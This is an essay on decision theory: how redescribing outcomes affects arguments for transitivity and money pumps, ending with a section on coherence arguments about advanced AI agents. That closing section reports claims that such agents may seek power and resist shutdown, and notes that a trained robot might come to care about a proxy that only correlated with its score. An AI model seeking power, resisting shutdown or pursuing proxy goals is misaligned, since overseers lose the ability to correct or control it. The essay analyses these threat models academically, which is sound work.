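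A Humean can't rely on external limits without giving up her view, so she has to defend the internal ones. Here Filipović's argument seems to prove too much. The flat-hunter ranks the first flat above the third and below the second, and has reasons for both rankings. But these are reasons for comparing one flat with another, and they don't give her two attitudes to living in the first flat. Once she has it, she doesn't care which of the others she refused. Under internal limits, then, there are only three outcomes, and her preferences among them are cyclic.

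They may also show that Herb is irrational, if we take his stated aim seriously. Suppose he expects Fiat to return 8%, Renault 6% and Volkswagen 4%. Fiat's return is the same whether or not Volkswagen is also on offer. If the return is all he wants, the shares differ for him only in their returns, and he gives up half the return for nothing when he chooses Volkswagen over Fiat. He then fails to take the means to his own end, which every moderate Humean counts as irrational. Thoma's account of instrumental rationality supports this verdict, because she judges choices by people's basic desires for features of outcomes and allows that someone's preferences over whole outcomes can misrepresent those desires.

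In Filipović's variant, Herb thinks Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Filipović means it to show that banning descriptions of the form "X when Y is the alternative" would not be enough. But the variant makes the Humean's job easier, because Herb's preference now rests on a belief about returns. If his other two preferences also rest on returns, he must expect Fiat to return more than Renault, Renault more than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen more than Fiat, which is impossible. Hume allowed that a passion could be called unreasonable when it rests on a false judgment, though he put the fault in the judgment.

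In the remaining case, Herb truly hates holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, and would pay to avoid it. His return is then not his only objective, even if he says it is. He passes every internal test of rationality, and a Humean should probably agree that he is rational. His taste is very odd, but so is preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger, which a Humean allows. The Humean therefore has to concede to Broome that any pattern of choices could be rational for somebody with strange enough concerns. She need not follow the extreme Humean, since she can still criticise the flat-hunter and the Herb who wants only money, though not on the basis of their choices alone.

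## Money pumps and coherence arguments when outcomes are redescribed

The usual explanation of why the flat-hunter should mind being inconsistent is that cyclic preferences can cost her money by exposing her to money pumps. Gustafsson traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a job candidate keeps paying a dean to swap contracts until he has his first one back.

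### Three trades and a stolen shirt

Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip, and a seller offers him three swaps at $1 each. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he pays $1 to go to Rome instead. He prefers home to Rome, so he pays another $1 to stay at home. The seller then offers him the climb again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third dollar. He now has the trip he started with and is $3 poorer.

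Maurice still loses when home is split into Hr and Hm, but the loss occurs at a different point. On the earlier numbers, Hr is worth 3, R is worth 2, M is worth 1 and Hm is worth 0. The first swap takes Maurice from 1 to 2 and the second from 2 to 3. When the seller brings up the mountains again, Maurice's day at home changes from Hr to Hm, so its value falls from 3 to 0 before he has decided anything. He pays the third dollar to get back to 1.

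Broome therefore denies that the loss counts against Maurice. In a passage Filipović quotes from the 1993 essay, Broome compares the seller to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and then sells it back to him. Rationality can't protect anyone from "that sort of sharp practice", so falling victim to it isn't evidence of irrationality.

Filipović replies that the seller has no unfair advantage, such as extra knowledge. The seller trades in ordinary goods and doesn't care how Maurice describes them. If transitivity matters because it protects people from such traders, it should have protected Maurice, who ranks his four outcomes transitively. Filipović concludes that transitivity over finely described outcomes gives no protection.

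This overlooks what Maurice could do if he knew that all three offers were coming. He could see that giving up Rome for home would lead him back to the mountains, $3 poorer, so he would pay $1 for Rome, which he prefers to the mountains, and stop there. Maurice knows as much about the trips as the seller does, but the seller gets the other two dollars only if Maurice doesn't expect the third offer or ignores it. Gustafsson accepts a money-pump argument only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational.

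Maurice can avoid this pump by planning ahead, whether or not he splits home into separate outcomes, so the pump doesn't show that cyclic preferences are irrational either. Showing that requires a pump that works on people who plan ahead.

### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson's *Upfront Money Pump* is designed for such people. Maurice again holds the mountaineering trip, and he knows that the seller will make these offers in this order:

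1. He can pay $1 to keep the climb, and the seller will go away.
2. If he refuses, he can swap the climb for a day at home at no charge.
3. If he refuses that too, he can swap the climb for Rome at no charge.

If he refuses all three, he keeps the climb and pays nothing.

Suppose first that Maurice has only three outcomes and the cycle H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. He works backwards from the last offer, where he would take Rome because he prefers it to the climb. So the second offer is in effect a choice between home and Rome, and he would take home. The first offer is therefore a choice between staying home and paying $1 for the climb. He prefers the climb by enough to pay the dollar, so he pays for a trip he could have kept by refusing all three offers.

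Because of the order of Gustafsson's offers, the argument never relies on Maurice trusting himself to choose rationally after a mistake, which one might doubt he should do. Suppose he could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. He would take Rome there, but then refusing home at the second offer was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally. He would take home there, so refusing to pay at the first offer would mean giving up the climb for home to save a dollar. Given his preferences, that is irrational, so he has to pay at the first offer.

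Paying may look sensible, since Maurice can't make his later self refuse Rome. Gustafsson agrees that it is sensible given Maurice's preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents Maurice from getting the climb without paying.

The result changes if home is split into separate outcomes. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.1 on Maurice's scale. Staying home would mean giving up a climb, so home is Hm.

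| Where Maurice ends up | What he does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The climb, $1 poorer | Accepts the first offer | 0.9 |
| Home | Accepts the second offer | 0 |
| Rome | Accepts the third offer | 2 |
| The climb, nothing paid | Refuses every offer | 1 |

Working backwards, he would take Rome at the third offer, refuse home at the second and refuse to pay at the first. He goes to Rome and keeps his dollar. If he thought Rome was the real alternative to home at the second offer, home would be Hr, which has the number 3, and he would stay at home without paying. As long as each end point has one fixed number, someone who plans ahead reaches the end point with the highest number. He never ends up paying $1 to climb, because climbing for free is always worth more.

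So transitivity over fine outcomes protects Maurice from a money pump he can foresee, but anyone can get the same protection by redescribing outcomes.

### Caring about what you could have kept

Let A be the option an agent starts with, A-minus the same option with some money deducted, and B the option offered second. The agent pays because it prefers A-minus to B. But it could still prefer B to "A-minus when you could have kept A", in which case it refuses to pay at the first offer. Even the coffee drinker, who has no story like Maurice's, could avoid the money pump this way.

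Gustafsson uses his Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference to stop agents from escaping money pumps by redescribing outcomes. Under this principle, if rationality requires indifference between A-minus and "A-minus when you could have kept A", they count as the same outcome, and the agent still pays. He shows that rationality requires this indifference when he discusses people who avoid pumps by sticking to plans.

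On what Gustafsson calls the *Fine-Grained Approach*, outcomes include whether the agent has kept to its plan, because the agent cares about that. Maurice might plan to refuse every offer and keep the climb. At the last offer he would then compare "the climb, as planned" with "Rome, having broken my plan", and he could prefer the first even though he prefers Rome to the climb. Gustafsson asks why Maurice would care about his plan at that point. Whatever reasons he had for making it no longer apply, and having made it is not a reason to keep to it.

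Gustafsson says much the same about a preference for not being pumped. Once Maurice can no longer have the climb for free, that lost chance is a sunk cost, and caring about it for its own sake is irrational. At the first offer of the upfront pump, Maurice hasn't lost anything yet, since he could still refuse everything. But Gustafsson argues that Maurice can predict he would accept home at the second offer, so he should already treat the free climb as lost.

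Gustafsson allows some concern with the past. He discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. After the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat. On Gustafsson's account, she cares about fairness, so if her preference is rational, a treat given fairly and a treat given unfairly are different outcomes. Maurice's cowardice seems closer to this than to a sunk cost because, although it depends on an option he gave up, he is bothered by how he behaved.

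The argument against cyclic preferences therefore rests on the kind of requirement that Broome said was needed. Gustafsson calls it a "substantial restriction" on what people may rationally prefer, acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal decision theory, and cites Broome's 1993 essay in its support. The requirement is narrower than a complete theory of what is good for people, and many people will find the point about sunk costs convincing. But a moderate Humean can't accept the requirement. If somebody simply hates having paid for what she could have had for free, the Humean has no grounds for calling that preference irrational.

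Maurice can avoid the pump without redescribing the outcomes. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, considers a rule against ending up with a "covered" option. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and to everything that B beats. The free climb covers the climb at a cost of $1, but no option covers the free climb, Rome or home. Maurice would therefore refuse to pay, even with cyclic preferences. But he must sometimes choose against a preference, for instance by turning down the $1 climb when he expects to end up at home instead. Thoma thinks this may be acceptable if rationality applies to whole series of choices. Gustafsson objects that the backward reasoning that supports paying also applies to people who follow this rule.

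### Filipović's dilemma and his coarser outcomes

Mamou defends Humeanism by saying that decision theory assumes the description of an outcome already contains everything the agent cares about. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that this defence conflicts with money-pump arguments, so Humeans must either accept Broome's conclusions or give up money pumps as an effective justification for the axioms. His 2024 article extends the point to every finer description of outcomes.

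The second option may weaken the Humean position less than he suggests. The flat-hunter doesn't care which flats she turned down, so she can't escape by redescribing the outcomes. She prefers the first flat to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first. If she holds a lease on the first and someone offers her the third and then the second, she will pay a fee at the start to keep the first. A Humean can point this out without ruling out any single preference of hers. But the Humean loses an argument that would apply to everybody, including people who care about what they gave up.

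Filipović proposes that we stop splitting outcomes and describe them coarsely, as goods that a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. The description can still include some history. For example, $100 that you stole and $100 that someone gave you are different goods, because you can have either whatever the alternatives were. Hr and Hm are not different goods. Maurice therefore has cyclic preferences over three outcomes, and Filipović allows that Maurice may be rational. On this view, transitivity holds in some kinds of decision but not in others.

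To show how Maurice could act on such preferences, Filipović borrows from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges rules of choice by how well they perform in particular environments. If all three options are acceptable to Maurice, he can take the first one he is offered and stop, so no seller can lead him through a cycle of trades. Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had pumped them for money. Gustafsson does not think this finding weakens the argument, because if people change their preferences to stop losing money, they have learned its lesson.

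The proposal has several drawbacks. Without transitivity, no utility function represents Maurice's preferences, so expected utility theory can't be a complete account of rational choice. The proposal also undermines the other axioms. In Allais's gambles, for example, coarse outcomes don't distinguish "nothing" from "nothing, with regret", so independence becomes implausible too. Filipović accepts this, and observes that weakening every axiom would leave a theory with very little content. He also calls the proposal a brief draft, since someone still has to work out where transitivity applies.

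His rule for Maurice has another drawback. If the seller offers home first and the climb second, Maurice stays at home, even though he prefers the climb and thinks refusing it is cowardly. The rule protects his money by ignoring the preferences it was supposed to accommodate.

### Coherence arguments about AI agents

Writers on AI safety use similar reasoning to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by Elliott Thornley, sets out the usual version of this *coherence argument*. On this argument, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility is liable to choose *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and not better in any. It adds that sufficiently advanced AI agents will not choose such strategies, so they will act as expected utility maximisers. Many authors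 also claim that such agents will probably seek power and resist shutdown.

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they need further assumptions, such as that the agent will ignore what it has already turned down. Thornley describes an agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album: it prefers neither, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and Thornley proves that this policy never forces it to act against a preference. But the proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive.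 If Maurice followed the policy, he would sometimes have to stay at home when he would rather pay for the climb.

Whether a strategy is dominated also depends on what the agent cares about, so the emptiness problem returns. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws on the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that whole history of behaviour above every other. Coherence is therefore compatible with any behaviour, including behaviour that pursues no recognisable goal. This is the full split again, applied to complete histories instead of outcomes such as "home when Rome was the alternative".

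Suppose a warehouse robot looks after a crate that starts in the first of three bays. At each of ten steps, the robot can leave the crate where it is or use battery charge to carry it to either of the other two bays. This allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. If we allow the robot to have preferences over whole histories, every history is best under some utility function, even a history in which the robot carries the crate in circles until the end.

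Now suppose that the robot cares only about where the crate ends up and how much charge is left, and that it prefers more charge to less. It will then move the crate at most once. One history has no moves, ten have a single move to the second bay, and ten have a single move to the third. The other 59,028 histories waste charge. With outcomes limited in this way, the coherence argument predicts that the robot will not carry the crate in circles. It still doesn't predict which bay the robot prefers, and a robot that likes the crate where it is will do nothing. Whether the robot would also seek more charge, or stop people from moving the crate, depends on further facts about what it wants and can do.

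Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence arguments don't have to rule out any behaviour to be informative, because they may still show that some behaviour is more likely. This is a fair point, but how much more likely depends on what AI agents tend to care about. If every ranking of the robot's histories were equally probable, the chance that its favourite history wasted no charge would be 21 in 59,049, or about 1 in 2,800. Grace's conclusion requires agents to care about a much narrower range of things than this assumes.

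Broome needed to know which differences between outcomes an agent may rationally care about. A forecaster only needs to know which differences a robot does care about, and so can look for limits on those differences in places where Broome could not. A requirement of rationality is little help in predicting what the robot will do if the robot might not meet it. Thornley draws a similar contrast between philosophers, who argue that agents ought to satisfy the axioms, and writers on AI, who claim that advanced agents will.

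One likely source of limits is the way people build and train these systems. If developers score the robot only on the crate's final position and the charge it has left, training will discourage circling. If they want it to patrol the three bays all night, they will reward circling, and the charge it uses won't count as wasted. In both cases, we predict the robot's behaviour from knowing its job. Even then, a robot that scored well in training may have learned to care about something that only correlated with a good score, such as taking a particular route between the bays.
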